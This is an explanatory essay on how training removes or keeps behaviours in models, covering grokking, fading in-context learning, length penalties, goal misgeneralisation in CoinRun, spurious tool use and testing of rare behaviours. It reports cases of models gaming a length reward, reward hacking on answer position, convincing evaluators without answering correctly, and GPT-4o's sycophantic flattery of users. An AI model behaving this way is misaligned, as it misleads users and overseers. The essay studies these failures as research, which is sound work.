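Some training methods counteract weight decay. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) compared several on modular addition in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. One, feedback alignment, replaces part of the usual error calculation with fixed random numbers, so its updates don't follow the gradient of the loss exactly. Models trained this way fitted the training pairs but still failed on nearly all the others after 15,000 epochs.

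The researchers measured how much weight lay in directions where small changes have no effect on the training answers. The average was between 5.3 and 8.5 for methods that led to grokking, and between 26 and 135 for methods that didn't. They propose that weight decay normally removes this weight, but an update that isn't a true gradient can keep replacing it. The complete separation between the two groups of methods supports this explanation, but doesn't prove it, because the measure didn't predict which individual runs would grok within a method.

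Even among models that grok, how many neurons stay in use can depend on the training algorithm as well as the task. With standard training, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer ended up nearly unused. When Sager and colleagues gave every neuron a learning signal of equal size, almost all of them stayed in use. They found that a neuron tends to stay in use if its learning signal is large compared with the other terms in its update, such as weight decay.

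The researchers could remove the nearly unused neurons without affecting addition, but the model then took 1,204 epochs to learn subtraction instead of 652. A part that contributes nothing to the current task may still be useful if the developer plans to train the model on another task.

### Mechanisms that appear and then fade

In-context learning is the ability to learn a new task from examples in the input, without any change to the weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues found that this ability can disappear if training continues long enough (*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2023).

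Researchers showed transformers eight handwritten characters with labels, followed by another character to label. Three of the eight examples came from the same class as the final character, so the model could copy their label. Each class always had the same label during training, so the model could also memorise each class's label. To test whether the model was using the examples, the researchers randomly relabelled two classes as 0 and 1, so that memorised labels would not help.

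Accuracy on this test rose and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier researchers missed the decline because they stopped training at 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Singh and colleagues trained most of their models for up to 50 million steps. Making the models deeper didn't reliably prevent the decline, but adding classes slowed it, perhaps because each class then appeared less often.

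Weight decay, which penalises large weights, seemed to prevent the decline altogether. Varma and colleagues suggest that in-context learning is a general method, like the rotations in modular addition, and so needs smaller weights than memorising many labels. Weight decay would then preserve in-context learning for the same reason that it produced grokking, even if it also removes unused mechanisms.

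As in the addition experiment with less data, the ability faded even though it could still be useful to some users. Once the model had memorised the labels, it no longer needed the examples to do well in training, but a user who introduced new labels would still need it to read the examples.

#### A mechanism that survives with a different job

Parts of the mechanism can survive when the behaviour disappears. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied this in a two-layer transformer with two labelled examples in each input.

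In-context learning in this model relied on heads in both layers. First-layer heads attached information about each character to the label that followed it. Second-layer heads, called induction heads, used that information to find the label of the matching character and copy it to the output.

To see which strategy was stronger, the researchers swapped the labels of the two examples. A model that followed the examples would give the swapped label, while a model that relied on memory would give the one from training. Early on, the model followed the examples, but it later switched completely to the label from training. Even then, it usually needed the correct label to appear somewhere in the input, because it had learned to use its memory to choose between the labels it could see.

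The induction heads hardly changed during the switch. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, the models behaved much as they had before, except at checkpoints from the beginning of training. When they froze the embedding and first-layer weights, the model's behaviour stopped changing. During the switch, the first-layer heads had gone from attending to the previous item to attending to the current one, which changed what the induction heads copied.

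The induction heads are therefore repurposed. They remain in use after in-context learning disappears, so a researcher could not infer from their survival that in-context learning had survived, or from its disappearance that the heads were vestigial. A continued-training test should track what a mechanism does as well as whether it is still there.

The strategies also helped each other develop. In-context learning emerged quickly only because the memory-based strategy was slowly building the second-layer machinery that both used. When the researchers used the same image for the final character and its matching example, in-context learning persisted.

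#### Competing explanations for the decline

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, explain the decline with a simplified model in which a gate selects between following the examples and relying on memory. They identify conditions under which the gate favours the examples first and memory later, and find similar behaviour when fine-tuning a large language model. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) also finds competition between these two strategies in a two-layer transformer. Most of the learning involved four directions in the weights, three that supported in-context learning and one that stored memorised associations.

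*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes instead that the model is learning the memorised solution all along. A rough version of that solution also works on new tasks, much as a simple curve can fit new data better than one that passes through every old point. The model gets worse at new tasks as it completes the memorised solution. If this is correct, the in-context stage need not involve a separate mechanism that training later stops maintaining, so looking for vestigial remains of one would be misleading.

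### Traces of training that outlast their cause

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested whether a network's early training leaves traces after long training on something else. He trained pairs of small image classifiers from identical starting weights. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, using the same images in the same sequence.

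He compared the internal activity of each pair of networks using a score that is zero when the two represent the images in equivalent ways. Across five pairs, the score averaged 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.190 after 50,000. After 50,000 updates, the networks' accuracies differed by only 0.18 percentage points on average, although they still disagreed on about 3% of images. With five pairs, the apparent increase in the score could be due to chance, but the score showed no sign of falling towards zero.

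The differences could have persisted without being useful. Mutlu used no weight decay, so unused weights didn't shrink. Once both networks classified the training images well, training put little pressure on them to become more alike.

The differences may not be vestigial either, because two networks can organise the same information in different ways and use all of it. In a separate set of 20 pairs, Mutlu froze each network after 10,000 shared updates and trained a new classifier on its internal activity. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the new classifiers' accuracies differed by only 0.09 percentage points on average, so both networks had retained the information needed for the task. With 50 examples per digit, the gap was 0.58 points.

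It would help to train another pair of networks on the digits in the same order but with the images shuffled differently. If they ended up as far apart as the first pair, the score would reflect how sensitive training is to any early difference, rather than a lasting effect of learning one set of digits first.

### Charging a model for the length of its reasoning

A length penalty is a simple way to discourage idle reasoning. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token (a word or part of a word) reduces the reward by 0.0001. A 200-token passage then reduces it by 0.02, so training should favour removing the passage unless it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than two percentage points. Training would remove an idle passage, whether vestigial or incidental, but keep a calculation of the same length that raised accuracy by five points.

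The penalty would also remove a check that corrects one answer in a thousand. It removes any text whose benefit is smaller than the penalty for its length, even if that text helps a little. The size of the penalty works like the equivalence margin in a removal experiment, and we should choose it the same way.

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes a similar experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model was given a target length and received less reward the further its response was above or below that target. In a short run that mixed targets of 10 and 500 tokens, the model averaged about 270 tokens when the target was 10. It solved 86.5% of those problems, compared with 88.8% when the target was 500. Much of the extra text in the longer responses seems to have contributed little, although the 2.3-point gap is too large to dismiss without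 knowing its uncertainty.

A longer run with a target of 50 tokens had a very different result. After about 30,000 problems, the model had mostly stopped doing useful calculations and was adjusting its text to hit exactly 50 tokens. In one problem, runner A finished a 200-metre race in 18 seconds and beat B by 7 seconds, and the model had to work out how many metres ahead A finished. It wrote that the speeds and the time difference were known, then stated twice that the result was 14 metres. B took 25 seconds, so the correct answer is 56 metres.

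The model's useful reasoning disappeared because the reward for matching the target length outweighed the reward for doing the calculation. So if text disappears under a length penalty, that is evidence the text was idle only if accuracy holds up. The team's reward also penalised responses that were too short, so it could encourage padding as well as remove it. A better test would penalise only extra length and train separate copies of the model with increasing penalties, starting with a very small one. Text that disappeared at penalties too small to reduce accuracy would be the best candidate for idle reasoning.

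Even then, the model may have compressed the reasoning or moved it elsewhere. When the team gradually reduced the target length, the model often used its chain of thought only to plan the calculations, then did them in the visible answer. Someone who looked only at the chain of thought could easily conclude that the model no longer needed those calculations.

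## Testing whether a proxy still serves its objective in deployment

A coding model might learn to back up files before it changes them, perhaps by imitating careful programmers. If the developers reset the training environment after every task, wrongly deleting a file does no lasting harm, so the backups add nothing to the reward. Removing the backups, or training the model further with a small penalty for making them, would then suggest that they are useless, even though a user whose computer holds the only copy of a thesis still needs them.

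The opposite can happen too, when a proxy that helped throughout training becomes useless or harmful in use. In both cases the verdict changes because the inputs do. Let C(x) be a behaviour's contribution on inputs of type x, and s(x) the share of inputs of that type. The average contribution is

$$C = \sum_x s(x)\,C(x)$$

Suppose searching the web raises accuracy by 5 points on questions about recent events and lowers it by 0.5 points on all others. If 10% of training questions are about recent events, the average gain in training is 0.05 points, and searching appears useless. If 30% of users' questions are about recent events, the average gain in deployment is 1.15 points, even though searching has the same effect on each type of question.

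Reweighting like this works only for types of input we have already tested, not for new ones such as the unfamiliar strings that 18 of the parenthesis models classified by their first symbol.

### The coin and the keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The agents were small networks trained by reinforcement learning to play simple video games.

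In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It missed fewer coins than an agent that couldn't see them would have, so the coin may have had some influence. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

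Running to the end could mean that the agent had learned to move right or to reach the final wall. The researchers tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. The agent's behaviour and its critic therefore reflected different proxies, and anyone who examined only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

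In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but in the test levels this ratio was reversed. The agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying, and left the remaining chests unopened.

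A later version of the game, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, makes the arithmetic easy. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. With k keys in hand and c chests in the level, the agent can open

$$\text{chests opened} = \min(k, c)$$

In the training levels, each of the three keys lets the agent open one chest. In the test levels, the first three keys still do, but the other seven open nothing and take time to fetch. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with rewards that lost 0.1% of their value for each step of delay. At that rate, if the seven surplus keys took 140 steps to collect, a chest opened afterwards would be worth about 13% less.

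Collecting keys is therefore still functional in the test levels, because an agent that collected none couldn't open anything. But collecting more keys than there are chests is vestigial. It helped in training but no longer does, although the agent's weights haven't changed. Preventing the agent from collecting any keys would hide this, since the score would fall to zero. A better removal test would let the agent collect three keys and then stop it from collecting more.

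#### How many training cases have to separate them

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly at the true goal. They prove that if such levels are rare enough, an agent that always pursues the proxy can count as nearly optimal. For example, an agent that gets full marks on 99% of levels and nothing on the rest still averages 99%. An average score on similar test levels would also barely reflect these failures.

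How often training must separate the proxy from the objective varies by task. With ordinary training, the agent in the keys game kept misgeneralising until about 10% of the training levels had more keys than chests. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, exceptions in 1% of levels were enough. The range of the variation also matters. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a CoinRun level learned to find coins anywhere. But in a maze used by Langosco and colleagues, the agent kept relying on the cheese's usual location until that location varied over quite a large area.

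All of this works only if we know which proxy to look for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that search for levels with high regret, meaning levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These methods can be used without knowing the proxy, and they usually prevented misgeneralisation with fewer distinguishing levels than ordinary training. One of them did worse than ordinary training in the keys game, where it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past attempts. Testers could use the same kind of search to find cases where an unknown proxy fails, if they can reliably estimate the best possible score.

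### Proxies in language models

Researchers have recently found similar behaviour in language models. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, and let the model search the web or run Python code. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each training run, they added a particular piece of text to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. The text was irrelevant to whether a question needed a search, but in training it perfectly identified the factual questions.

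They then gave the model maths problems with and without the added text. Two of the additions were a tag that looked like a web-index label and an instruction to put the final answer between certain markers:

| Added text | Maths test | Search rate with the text | Search rate without it | Accuracy with the text | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 53.4% | 54.0% |
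| Web-index tag | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Answer-format instruction | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 48.8% | 57.4% |
| Answer-format instruction | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 93.4% |

On GSM8K, the tag raised the search rate by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so checking only final answers would probably miss the needless searches. The answer-format instruction caused fewer extra searches on GSM8K than the tag did but lowered accuracy much more, so it probably also hurt the answers in some way other than by causing searches.

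The model learned this habit only under certain conditions. Code-like text attached to the factual questions raised the search rate on maths by at most 3.5 points. When Yang and colleagues attached code-like text to the maths problems, the model didn't learn to run needless Python on factual questions. They suggest this is because it had hardly improved at maths during training, so it hadn't learned to use Python well enough for the text to trigger it. The habit also depended on how reliably the answer-format instruction went with factual questions. It was clear at 80% and almost absent at 70%, but they trained only one model per condition, so the true threshold could be somewhat different.

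The position of an answer can also become a proxy. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained language models on questions whose correct answer was always option A, and the models learned to favour that position. Further training on data without this pattern reversed the change, though unevenly.

A proxy might also come from a model's earlier training, where its origin is hard to trace. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids. The model always fetched the key when a locked door blocked the route. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key 17% of the time, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them,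 the model collected the key 67.3% of the time.

The detour may have done some harm. The model reached its goal in 71.4% of the two-route grids with a key and 75.5% of the same grids without one, but with about 100 pairs of attempts, a gap that small could be chance. Arghal and colleagues call the key "vestigial" and conjecture that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. We can call the habit idle in these grids, but they have no training records to confirm the conjecture, so we can't say whether the habit is vestigial or incidental.

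The origin is clearer for "I hope it is correct", which the open model Tülu 3 tended to add to its answers to two-part maths questions. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced the phrase to one part of the fine-tuning data, and models trained without the phrase in their data never used it. As with the goblins in GPT-5.5, the phrase helped the model imitate its examples but probably doesn't help users. It could even mislead users who take it as a sign of doubt. We could check by comparing how often answers with and without the phrase are wrong.

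### Testing in deployment

Yang and colleagues could detect the needless searches because they varied the added text and the need for a search separately. In training, the two always went together:

| | Question needs a search | Question doesn't need a search |
|---|---|---|
| **Added text present** | Seen in training | Reveals needless searches |
| **Added text absent** | Reveals missed searches | Seen in training |

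If the proxy was present in training only when the behaviour was useful, and absent only when it wasn't, testing those two combinations alone can't separate the proxy from the objective. The other two combinations also need testing, because the model may do something useless when the proxy is present and leave out something useful when it is absent.

Varying the added text shows what triggers a search, but to find out whether searching helps, we have to vary the searching itself. For the coding model's backups, a full test might go like this:

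1. Choose an outcome that reflects what users need, such as finishing the task without permanently losing a file. The number of backups would be a poor measure, and so would a rating given straight after the task, because the user might not notice a missing file for weeks.
2. Prepare tasks in which the signs of danger and the actual danger vary independently. Some should involve a command that looks destructive but isn't, and others a harmless-looking command that overwrites something important.
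3. Randomly assign comparable tasks to two copies of the model, one that makes backups and one that has had brief training without them. A separate system should save every file so that no user bears the cost of the experiment.
4. Compare the outcomes separately for each type of task.

Random assignment is necessary because the model may make more backups when a task looks risky. If we only compared past tasks with and without backups, we might find more lost files in the tasks with backups, which would make the backups look harmful. We should assign whole projects rather than single tasks if a backup made during one task could be useful in the next.

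We should also choose the types of task before looking at the results. If the backups made no difference to any of 20 types, and we tested each at the 5% level, we would still expect one apparent effect by chance. Types that we notice only afterwards are worth testing again on new tasks.

### Behaviour that earns reward and defeats its purpose

Some behaviours keep earning reward while working against what the designers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The report treats this as goal misspecification, where the goal given to the model is an imperfect proxy. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct, but the agent learned to pursue something else.

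OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses. It calls this an early assessment and does not report training versions with and without each change, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

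If OpenAI is right, the flattery earned reward even though it harmed users' interests. Calling it vestigial would wrongly suggest that a small penalty could remove it. Because the flattery earned good ratings, OpenAI would have to change what it rewarded to get rid of it for good.

Before the release, OpenAI had run a randomised test in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. The users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. None of OpenAI's evaluations before the release specifically measured sycophancy.

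Randomisation makes two groups comparable, but it can't correct a poorly chosen outcome measure. If users' ratings favour flattery, training on them will encourage flattery, which will then raise the model's score in any test that relies on ratings. The test also compared two models that differed in several ways, so it couldn't isolate the effect of any one behaviour.

The timing of the measurement may also have mattered. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, a user may enjoy hearing that a business plan is brilliant but regret acting on the praise six months later.

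We could test agreement directly by asking the model each question twice, once with the user stating a correct opinion and once an incorrect one. The overall rate of agreement is not very informative, because agreement is useful when the user is right. A model that agrees with 95% of correct opinions and 20% of incorrect ones is mostly responding to the facts, while one that agrees with 95% and 90% is mostly responding to the user's opinion.

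### Behaviours that matter only rarely

Suppose the coding model's backups save a file in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks has only about a 10% chance of including even one where a backup matters. The backups will look useless in most tests of that size, but a service that handles a million tasks a day would lose about 100 files a day without them.

A test with no failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If each task has an independent probability p of going wrong, the probability that n tasks all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

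$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So if the model completes 3,000 tasks without backups and loses no files, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. That limit is ten times the rate in the example, and at a million tasks a day it would allow up to 1,000 lost files a day. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks without a failure. By the same rule, the CoinRun agent's 114 passes through the wall show that it would go through at least 97% of the time under those conditions.

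The 3/n limit holds only if the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks in deployment. Results from 3,000 tasks in a training environment don't give a limit for the failure rate on users' computers. Repeating 100 tasks 30 times each is also much less informative than testing 3,000 different ones. Someone must also be able to recognise a failure, which is difficult if nobody misses the file until later.

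We can stage accidents instead of waiting for them. For example, we could arrange for 200 commands to delete the wrong file and see how often the model's backup restores it. If it does so 180 times, the backups work in about 90% of such accidents. We would then use deployment records to estimate how often accidents happen. This takes far fewer tasks than detecting the difference in ordinary use, which would need nearly 80,000 tasks in each condition. However, staged accidents may be easier to recover from than real ones.

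We could also sample more heavily from the tasks where accidents are most likely. If 1% of tasks involve deleting files and all the accidents happen there, an overall accident rate of one in 10,000 becomes one in 100 among those tasks. A random sample of 300 of them would then have about a 95% chance of including an accident. We would still need a random sample of the other tasks in case some accidents happen there too.

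#### Weighing the two possible mistakes

We can remove a behaviour that is useful or keep one that is useless, and the costs are rarely equal. Let r be the probability that a task needs the behaviour, d the reduction in the chance of harm when it does, L the loss from that harm, and c the cost of the behaviour each time. Keeping it is worthwhile if

$$r\,d\,L > c$$

If accidents happen in one task out of 10,000, backups prevent 90% of the losses, and a lost file costs the user $5,000, a backup is worth 45 cents per task on average. If each backup costs one cent, the behaviour is well worth keeping. If we knew only that 3,000 tasks without backups had gone well, the accident rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in 1,000, and a backup could be worth up to $4.50, so the clean record would be a poor reason to remove the behaviour.

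By contrast, a modest test is enough for a verbal habit such as mentioning goblins, because wrongly removing it might disappoint a few users, while keeping it would irritate others. The value of c should also include harmful side effects, such as a needless web search revealing a private question to another company.

It also matters how quickly we could notice and undo a mistake. Users and staff spotted the problem with GPT-4o within days, and OpenAI then took about 24 hours to return fully to the earlier version. Getting the coding model to make backups again might be just as quick, but it wouldn't bring back the files that users lost in the meantime. A developer who wanted to stop the backups could therefore start with projects that already keep old versions of every file, where a mistake would do little damage.
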